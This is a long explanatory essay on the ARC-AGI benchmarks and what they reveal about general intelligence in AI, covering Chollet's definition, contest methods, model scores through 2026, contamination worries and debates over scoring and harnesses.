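The training goal does not settle whether a language model has a general ability either. "It only predicts the next word" describes how the model learned, and predicting the next line of a proof or a detective story can require much more than grammar. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" warned against assuming that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. By the same reasoning, a machine that works differently from people may still have a general ability.

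*The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) defines a general AI as one that performs tasks across a huge number of domains, including some that were unknown when its makers created it. Language models plainly meet the first half of this definition. Whether they are general depends on the clause about unknown domains, which none of the tests in the table was designed to check.

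The 2011 division depended on these two halves of the definition going together. A program with one skill could not handle surprises, and a program with every skill would have to be able to learn, since nobody could write that many skills by hand. Training on the web then produced systems with thousands of skills, but whether they could acquire a new one was a separate and open question. Goertzel's exception for tasks that no competitor has seen therefore matters even more for language models than for the programs of 2011, but it is also harder to apply. With a team of programmers, the examiner only has to keep the task secret. With a model trained on most of what people have published, the examiner also needs a task that resembles nothing anyone has written down.

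## ARC-AGI-1, a test built to resist narrow methods, 2019 to 2024

In 2011 Goertzel thought that a varied set of tasks no competitor had seen might keep out narrow programs. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built such a test and introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He thought the field needed it because researchers kept comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as Go or a video game, although a team can raise a machine's skill at any one task without making it more intelligent.

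### Buying skill

Chollet described two ways to give a program skill at a known task. Engineers can work out the solution themselves and build it into the program, as Deep Blue's team did with chess, or they can supply training data. His example of the second is a program with a table that stores every situation it has met, along with a good response. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. It can hardly go beyond what the table contains, but with unlimited data it could play any video game well, because some stored situation would always be close enough.

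He also pointed to OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It also could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, which makes it misleading in machines. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities they could have applied to learning other things. A machine's skill at chess may come from its engineers instead. Chollet concluded that no single task can show that a machine is intelligent, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks.

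A task can be new to a machine without being new to the people who built it. The scripted coffee robot has never been in the stranger's kitchen, but its makers planned for the coffee machine. Chollet used the term "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Testing it means keeping the tasks secret from the developers too. He still thought a robot that could pass the coffee test would show broad flexibility, although by his own argument training data could also produce that skill.

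### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much one values each of them.

The last three terms all refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program the system already contains before learning. Experience is the useful new information the system receives while learning, measured on the same scale. A repeated lesson adds nothing to this total once the system has learned it, so a slow learner accumulates more experience from repetition than a fast one. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the system in its initial state and the shortest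 program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a program that learns from two examples, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but it mislabels a new case, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right. The task has some generalization difficulty because the simplest rule for the old cases fails on the new one.

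Suppose two systems both reach full skill, 1, at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The one that needs 0.4 of experience scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the one that needs 0.9 scores 0.5. A program that already contains the whole solution has priors of 1 and a generalization difficulty of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The scores also depend on which tasks are included. Chollet chose the tasks that people can learn, and did not present his definition as the only valid one. Test designers can use his definition to decide what to control. If test-takers start with similar priors, see the same few examples, and face tasks that are new to them and their developers, differences in skill should mostly reflect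 differences in intelligence.

The formula does not account for how much computing a system uses. Chollet mentioned computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency one could add, but thought information efficiency mattered most at the time.

### The puzzles

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which he later renamed ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, and each pair consists of an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to choose the size of the output grid and fill it in. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colors, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. Chollet allowed three tries, which later contests cut to two.

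In one puzzle, the input grid contains scattered small shapes and the output contains just one of them. After one demonstration, the rule might be to keep the red shape, the largest shape or the one nearest the top. If the next demonstration keeps a blue shape from the bottom corner, that rules out color and position. The actual rule is to keep the shape that appears most often, so the solver has to count the shapes in the test input, pick the most common one and draw it correctly.

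The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. They draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or early childhood. It includes knowing that objects hold together and that some pursue goals, counting small numbers, and recognizing basic geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside.

Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand because competitors can exploit regularities in machine-made tests like the ones Tim Tyler had suggested to Goertzel. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who later took the private set scored 97% and 98%.

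Chollet thought a program able to solve ARC at a human level could also learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of demonstrations, because it would share people's core knowledge. He called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hope that chess programs would lead to broad abilities. He also warned that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and planned public contests because he thought competitors would soon find any that existed.

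### Brute-force search in 2020

Competitors found a partial shortcut in the first contest, which the data-science site Kaggle hosted in 2020. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force. He wrote a library of grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and filling in shapes, and a program that searched for combinations that turned the demonstration inputs into the right outputs. The program then applied those combinations to the test input. With suitable operations, it takes three steps to solve the shape-counting puzzle by splitting the grid into objects, choosing the most common one and cropping to it.

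Long rules are much harder to find this way because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with length, as it does in chess. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 sequences of two operations but 100 million sequences of four.

In 2019 Chollet had suggested that a solver might search through programs written in a language based on core knowledge. But he wanted the language to be abstract enough to express any ARC rule, and the solver to reuse pieces of programs that had worked on earlier puzzles. Wind supplied the operations himself, so in Chollet's terms much of the 20% came from the developer's prior knowledge.

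ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), an analysis by Chollet, estimated that basic enumeration could solve up to 50% of the puzzles, so perhaps half of them were poor tests of the ability he had in mind. Language models could solve hardly any. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although GPT-4o could pass university exams. Chollet took this as evidence that such models retrieve and apply memorized procedures but cannot put together a new one when a task requires it.

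### Training during the test in 2024

In June 2024 the ARC Prize, which Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of the private puzzles within a computing limit. Nobody won it. The best team to publish its method, the ARChitects, reached 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not release its code.

The leading entries used neural networks that kept learning during the test. According to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), teams first trained a network with around a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on ARC puzzles, then trained it further on the test puzzles during the contest.

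*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes practice puzzles from each test puzzle's demonstrations, because the test puzzle's answer isn't available for training. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, the program hides the output of one and trains the network to predict it from the other two. Hiding each output in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers. Rotating and reflecting each practice puzzle gives eight versions of it, and swapping colors gives many more. These altered puzzles are usable because a rule such as "keep the most common shape" usually works in any color or direction.

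The network trains briefly on up to 250 such examples, changing only a small set of added parameters. It then solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and the program reverses the transformations and takes a vote among the answers. The network starts each new puzzle with a fresh set of added parameters.

Training a small network on each puzzle's examples, along with transformed copies of them, raised its score from 5% to 29% on a sample of 80 puzzles. Without the transformed copies, the network lost more than half of its successes. A larger network solved 53.0% of the public evaluation puzzles, and 61.9% when combined with a method that writes and checks short programs, so the two methods evidently solved partly different puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues described 61.9% as average human performance, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives 77% as the average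 for paid online workers on the same set.

In 2019, Chollet judged that no existing machine-learning method, including deep learning, could make real headway on ARC. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) of the MindsAI team argue that a network should be judged together with its training procedure. A trained network may lack the concepts a new puzzle needs, but further training can create them. This is close to Chollet's view that intelligence lies in acquiring a skill rather than in the skill itself, and he later listed test-time training among the legitimate ways for a system to adapt to new tasks.

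Still, part of the teams' scores came from extra training data and the developers' knowledge of the benchmark. Akyürek and colleagues trained their network on synthetic puzzles, although Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate artificially. Developers who had studied the benchmark also chose the rotations and color swaps, knowing which changes leave most of its rules intact.

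### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had far surpassed all earlier scores. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it in two configurations, with six and 1,024 attempts per puzzle.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | Score on 400 public puzzles | Estimated cost per semi-private puzzle |
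|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | $4,560 |

The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test their models. The costs are later estimates based on the prices of a similar OpenAI model. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. With 1,024 attempts, o3 produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle. The extra attempts cut the failure rate on the semi-private set from 24.3% to 12.5% but used about 172 times as much computing.

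Chollet could only guess how o3 worked. He thought it searched through possible chains of reasoning, each serving as a small program in plain language, while another model judged which were promising. That would let o3 combine known procedures in new ways, which he thought earlier language models could not do. He called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that putting more computing power into GPT-4 could not have produced it.

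Chollet did not think o3 was AGI. Even with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, it missed about 9% of the public set, including some puzzles that people find straightforward. Early tests suggested it might score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, where a smart person would still score over 95%. Chollet proposed that we will know AGI has arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

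*OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich also considered the result a very impressive leap, but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how o1 and o3 worked. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because Chollet had always meant test-takers to have those puzzles, though he had expected them to be unnecessary. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much of the score was due to it.

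OpenAI's o3 gained skill by using more computing on each puzzle. Chollet's formula adjusts for a system's built-in knowledge and training data, but not for this computing. After o3, ARC Prize required entrants to report their costs along with their scores.

The rise from 5% to 75.7% in one year resembles the jump Goertzel had predicted, but it is weak evidence for his explanation, cognitive synergy. OpenAI's o1 had scored between GPT-4o and o3, and much of the gain came from using far more computing power. Other methods were also catching up without such a jump. By the time OpenAI announced o3, a combination of many low-compute Kaggle entries could solve 81% of the private puzzles.

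### The 75-million-parameter specialist

General models kept improving and became far cheaper. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% to 98% of the puzzles for about 50 to 60 cents each, according to TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*. o3's best score had cost thousands of times more. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) identifies a second way to get high scores, training small models specifically on ARC data.

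Some of these specialized systems are tiny. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and is not trained before the test. It starts from random numbers for each puzzle and looks for the most compact description of that puzzle alone. It solves about 20% of the evaluation puzzles, about the same share as Wind's program solved on the private set. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises a draft answer, reached 45%.

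In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported a much higher score for a specialist model. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 75 million parameters. The researchers had wanted a program to guide an evolutionary search, but the search worked less well than they had hoped. The model they built to supply it with candidate answers gave better results.

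The model uses 14 symbols: the ten colors and four markers, such as one for the end of a row. It receives one demonstration and a new input, and predicts the output cell by cell. Cognizant's researchers gave each cell its row and column coordinates to preserve the grid's layout. They trained the model on recolored, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of puzzles, and had it predict four symbols at a time, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%. Simple checks then discard impossible answers, such as a grid of the wrong size, and the model ranks the remaining candidates.

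The training data included the demonstrations from the public evaluation puzzles, but not the test answers. Training from scratch and answering the 400 puzzles took a little over four hours on one graphics processor, or less than 40 seconds per puzzle. Eight such models together scored about 80%.

### What a pass means

Under the 2011 definition, Cognizant's result shows that people can game ARC-AGI-1. A model with 14 symbols solved about three-quarters of the public puzzles, roughly as many as the survey's average person, but it cannot read a sentence or play noughts and crosses. The technology site The Decoder was already making a similar complaint about larger systems in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, which argued that the contest had produced specialized puzzle solvers instead of general intelligence.

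However, the small model had to infer each puzzle's rule from a few demonstrations, as the test requires, rather than look up the answers. Chollet's definition allows for this, because it measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, and a system can learn efficiently within a very small range. The result counts against his prediction that a program able to solve ARC would have roughly the same range as people. He based that prediction on the core knowledge the program and people would share, but a network can evidently learn enough about objects, counting and symmetry to solve colored grids without being able to use that knowledge anywhere else.

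Both specialist and general models can pass ARC-AGI-1, so a high score alone isn't enough to tell which kind of system produced it. Claude's score looks like part of a general ability because of everything else Claude can do, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Low scores were more useful because, between 2020 and 2024, they exposed a weakness in language models that most other tests had missed.

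The successful systems all adapt to a puzzle after seeing it. The small networks train on its demonstrations, and the large models write and check long chains of reasoning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* likewise attributes the rise in scores to computing at test time rather than to larger training runs. Researchers could learn this lesson about building AI systems from the benchmark even though narrow programs could also do well on it.

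### Public and private scores

Cognizant's 76% comes from the public puzzles, which have been on the web with their answers since 2019. Even a team that never trains on the answers can raise its score by trying many designs and keeping the best. The ARChitects' 53.5% in 2024 came from private puzzles, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a researcher who publishes as mvakde plotted a small model's public score of 27.5% on a chart of private scores, and disclosed the mismatch.

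o3 scored seven points higher on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones with six attempts, and four points higher with 1,024. These gaps prove little, because with only 100 semi-private puzzles, luck alone can easily move a score by four points in either direction. But the pattern is common. Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses for such models, found that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private puzzles, The Decoder reported.

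A private set helps less if its puzzles closely resemble the public ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues concluded that its training data must have contained a lot of ARC material, although they could not tell how much this had helped or whether Google had done it on purpose. They now think a model can become overprepared for puzzles it has never seen if it has learned enough from similar ones. ARC Prize began replacing the benchmark with ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The best private score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 91.25% by December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

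## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 2025 and 2026

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after it announced o3's score on the original benchmark. The new puzzles kept the same format, with colored grids, a few demonstrations and two tries at each answer. The designers mainly wanted to defeat brute-force search, the method that had won the 2020 contest. They removed every evaluation puzzle that a program in that contest had solved and wrote replacements whose rules take more steps to carry out.

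Each extra step multiplies the combinations that a search program has to try, so longer rules are a much bigger problem for it than for a person. People do take longer, though. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the next benchmark in the series, reports that they took an average of about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. Some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also require the solver to read a shape as a symbol. For example, a mark beside an object might determine which way the object moves.

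ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and describes them as 100% solvable. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this means at least two people solved all or part of each puzzle. Its author knew of nobody who had solved all 120 puzzles in the semi-private set.

The change lowered the scores of small specialist models. Cognizant's 75-million-parameter transformer solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of the public ARC-AGI-2 ones. Search still solved some puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for a short program to account for the demonstrations, keeping and varying the most promising candidates. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30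 seconds of CPU time on each.

### The contest's rise from 24% to 91.25%

The yearly ARC Prize contest gives each system at most twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to work through 240 hidden puzzles, half semi-private and half private. Systems have no internet connection, which rules out commercial models such as GPT and Claude because they run on their makers' servers.

Chollet and colleagues reported that the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 scored 24% on the private puzzles, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winner, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, trained a language model with four billion parameters on a large collection of synthetic puzzles. It then trained the model further on each test puzzle's demonstrations, as the leading entries of 2024 had done. ARC Prize (2025) listed higher scores for systems outside the contest, with 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for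 a harness that Poetiq had built around Gemini 3 Pro.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with a score of 91.25%, competing with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian nonprofit project. Three other teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached in the 2024 or 2025 contests. According to the project's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 3,543 teams took part and Chen's system relied on open-source AI. Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning (working with explicit rules or programs) and adaptation during the test.

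Another entry, described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), shows in more detail where such gains can come from. The paper reports 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles using three models with publicly available weights: the NVARC model, which only fills in grids, and two general reasoning models from the Qwen family.

| Model | Starting score | Score after their changes |
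|---|---|---|
| NVARC grid model, 4 billion parameters | 29.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion parameters | 26.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion parameters | not given | 56.7% |

The 27-billion-parameter model had time for only one long attempt at each test input. On the contest's hardware it could generate about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in twelve hours. The hidden puzzles contain roughly 340 test inputs, which leaves about 62,000 tokens for each.

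Nguyen and Trinh therefore limited the length of the model's reasoning and had it start a long first attempt at every input before it began a second attempt at any. After each answer, the model wrote a short Python program for the same rule and ran it on the demonstrations. A program that reproduced all of them usually gave a good second answer. These changes, along with extra training on 1,036 of the model's own correct solutions, raised its score to 44%. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.4% with no time limit, so most of the improvement came from fitting what the model could already do into twelve hours.

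The largest model had a memory problem instead. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer has many blocks of parameters, 512 in this case, but uses only a few of them for any one token. All the blocks still take up memory, so Nguyen and Trinh removed many of them, choosing which to keep based on records of which were active on ARC training puzzles. This freed space for the model to work on more puzzles at once.

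The pruned model is partly specialized, since its makers kept the parts that ARC puzzles use. But the broad models gained far more from this work than the grid model did, and both ended well ahead of it on the same hardware. Goertzel and Wigmore's stronger hypothesis predicts the opposite, that a simpler special-purpose system will beat an incomplete general one at any given task.

### Training on look-alikes

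ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's color codes in a test on ARC-AGI-2, although its prompt had not mentioned them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a company could overprepare a model without seeing a private puzzle. The company could have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, train on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles would then resemble puzzles the model had already practiced.

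The foundation believes this happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. The color code is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence of how much they raised the scores, because a model could know the colors and still have to work out every rule.

Training on synthetic puzzles does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 of them from 12,000 rules and discarded any that a set of simple tricks could solve. Training on them never produced a better grid model than training on 1,920 real puzzles. But their puzzles were poor imitations of the real ones. A typical input had 750 cells, about twice as many as in the public evaluation set. The output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of cases, compared with 70% in the real puzzles. NVARC won in 2025 with millions of synthetic examples, so a company with more realistic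 puzzles and far more computing power could plausibly gain a lot.

Because of this risk, the foundation concluded that the private tasks must differ in kind from anything it publishes, and it designed ARC-AGI-3 accordingly.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, on March 25, 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described the format as "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

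In ARC Prize's game cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. A picture in the top left corner shows the pattern the player should reproduce. Nobody tells the player any of this. A person presses a few keys, sees the container turn, guesses what the picture is for, and learns from the next few moves whether the guess was right.

ARC-AGI-3's games are meant to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning. ARC-AGI-1 mostly tested model-building, because each puzzle presented its evidence at the start. Opening levels are easy enough that random key presses sometimes win, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. Like the puzzles, the games use only core knowledge such as objects, geometry and simple physics. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

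ARC-AGI-3 is close to the one kind of test Goertzel was willing to accept in 2011, a varied set of tasks that no competitor has seen. Games that look different might still be solvable with the same trick, so the designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were too similar. The designers also rejected any level that random play won more than once in 10,000 tries, though they made allowances for the opening levels.

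ARC Prize published only 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and were deliberately made different, so practicing on the public games should help only a little. To show how little a public score means, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves recorded from human players.

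### The square in the scoring rule

For each level a system finishes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline and squares the result:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

| AI actions, where the human baseline is 10 | Score for the level |
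|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 10 | 100% |

The square penalizes systems that try things at random until something works. It also makes steady improvement look sudden. Suppose that a human needs 10 actions and four successive models need 80, 40, 20 and 10. The first model scores 0%, because ARC Prize stops a test once the model has used five times the human number of actions. The others score 6%, 25% and 100%. Efficiency doubles each time, but someone who sees only the scores might think that nothing happened for years before a breakthrough.

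Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth is worth five times as much as the first, and a system that gets stuck before the fifth can score at most 67%.

At launch the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. Under that rule most people would not have scored 100%. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and a typical player 14, the typical player would get 51%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledged that a single weak level also pulled a player's total below 100%, with no way to make up the loss on other levels. On April 14 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player who finished the level and let a system earn credit for being up to 1.15 times as efficient as that player. A whole game still cannot score more than 100%.

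momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a LessWrong post, dismissed the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis that gives the desired result. momom2 argued that the rule guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below them, and comes close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a system matches the best human.

Part of this criticism is right. People score 100% because their own results define the scale. A game qualifies even if only two of its ten testers finish it, and the baseline excludes everyone who fails a level. When four people finish, the third-best result sets the standard, which is better than what most of the ten testers managed. But "yes or no" is an exaggeration, since a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline still earns a quarter of the points. The squaring also explains only part of the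 low scores in early 2026. Any model that had finished most levels of every game within the limit of five times the human actions would have scored more than 1%, and no model scored that high.

### From under 1% to 100% in 2026

Simple programs made the first progress. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize ran a preview contest with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% using a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. The runner-up kept a map of every screen it had reached. Both explored as much of each game as they could to increase their chance of stumbling on a win.

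General-purpose models started lower, with all the leading models scoring below 1% at the full launch in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. The revised paper in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

In May the foundation published an analysis of 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described the main patterns. The models often noticed what an action did but could not combine these observations to understand how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotates the container by its fourth move and the key that pours paint by its sixth, but it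 never worked out that it should line up the container and then pour to copy the picture.

The models also mistook unfamiliar mechanics for those of Tetris, Pong, Frogger and several other existing games. GPT-5.5 guessed that one game might be Breakout, with bricks at the top and a paddle, and spent its moves accordingly, but the game was about key combinations. Knowledge from the web had been a large advantage in Pokémon, but here it misled the models. The designers had intended this when they avoided similarities to existing games.

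Scores then rose fast. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this result "scandalously bad and scandalously good" because the model solved few games that most people could beat but did about 20 times as well as GPT-5.5. Alberto noted that if the trend continued, ARC-AGI-3 would be within reach by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% soon afterwards.

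ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the harness ARC Prize uses for every company and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking what was on the screen, roughly what the models in the May analysis had failed to do.

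| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | With the company's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

The rise resembles the jump Goertzel predicted for tests of unfamiliar tasks, but squaring efficiency in the score exaggerates it. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had differed only in efficiency, Astra's standard score, eight times Sol's, would mean that it needed about a third as many moves. The totals don't show how much of the difference came from efficiency and how much from finishing more levels.

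Contest entrants also improved quickly, although they had only one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview, took an interim prize in the summer with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. In December Tufa won the contest with 72.56%, 1.4 points ahead of Chen in second place. Tufa's score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, though the two were tested on different sets of hidden games. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

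### Which harness is fair

At launch, ARC Prize refused to use any harness for its official scores. Every model received the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and should try to win. Each model's reply was returned to it on the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. The foundation argued that scores from a harness written for the games would measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. It compared a fair test to a person walking into its testing center with no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3, no briefing and no special tools.

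Its main evidence came from a harness that Duke University researchers built around Opus 4.6, which let the model run Python code to search its own record of the game. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that handmade harnesses help on games their makers know but not on unfamiliar ones.

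The details do not fit that conclusion well. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the researchers built their harnesses using three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, without access to the rest of the public set. If so, TR87 and BP35 were both new to them, and the harness worked on one but failed on the other. The harness is therefore unreliable, which is still a good reason not to treat 97.1% as a measure of general ability. But two games chosen from 25 cannot show how often a harness works on new games.

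The foundation also inferred from the 97.1% that seeing the grid was not what held the models back, since the same model could play well with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper on the offline contest, argues instead that perception matters more than planning. Both may be right about different systems. A model that receives the screen as 4,096 numbers has to work out which of them form an object, and this may be much harder for a small open model than for Opus 4.6.

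In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 after it changed two settings but not the model itself. One setting kept the model's chain of reasoning from one move to the next, whereas the official harness discarded it after every action. The other, called compaction, summarized old material when the record grew too long instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* summarized OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it.

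Chollet mostly agreed. He ruled out harnesses that people make for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. He thought companies using different settings created a parity problem, but an acceptable one as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. By September ARC Prize was publishing two scores, one with its standard harness and one with what it calls a provider adapter, which keeps the company's own record of the model's reasoning.

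The foundation's comparison with a person at a testing center supports OpenAI on this point. A person who presses a key to test an idea remembers the idea when the screen changes, but a model that loses its reasoning after each move has only its notes. The standard score therefore partly measures how well the model takes notes. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so more effort made up for some of the lost memory but not all of it.

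With the standard harness, the full test also cost less at maximum effort than at medium effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because a model that thinks longer before each move finishes the games in fewer moves.

The standard harness has the advantage of treating every company alike and letting outsiders see what the model carries forward. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning on the company's own servers, where outsiders cannot read it, and a company could in principle build help for a benchmark into a feature that looks general. The ranking also depends on which is used, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but Astra with its adapter has the highest score of all. The standard harness seems better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems better for judging whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because the games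 were not meant to test how it copes with forgetting its reasons after every move.

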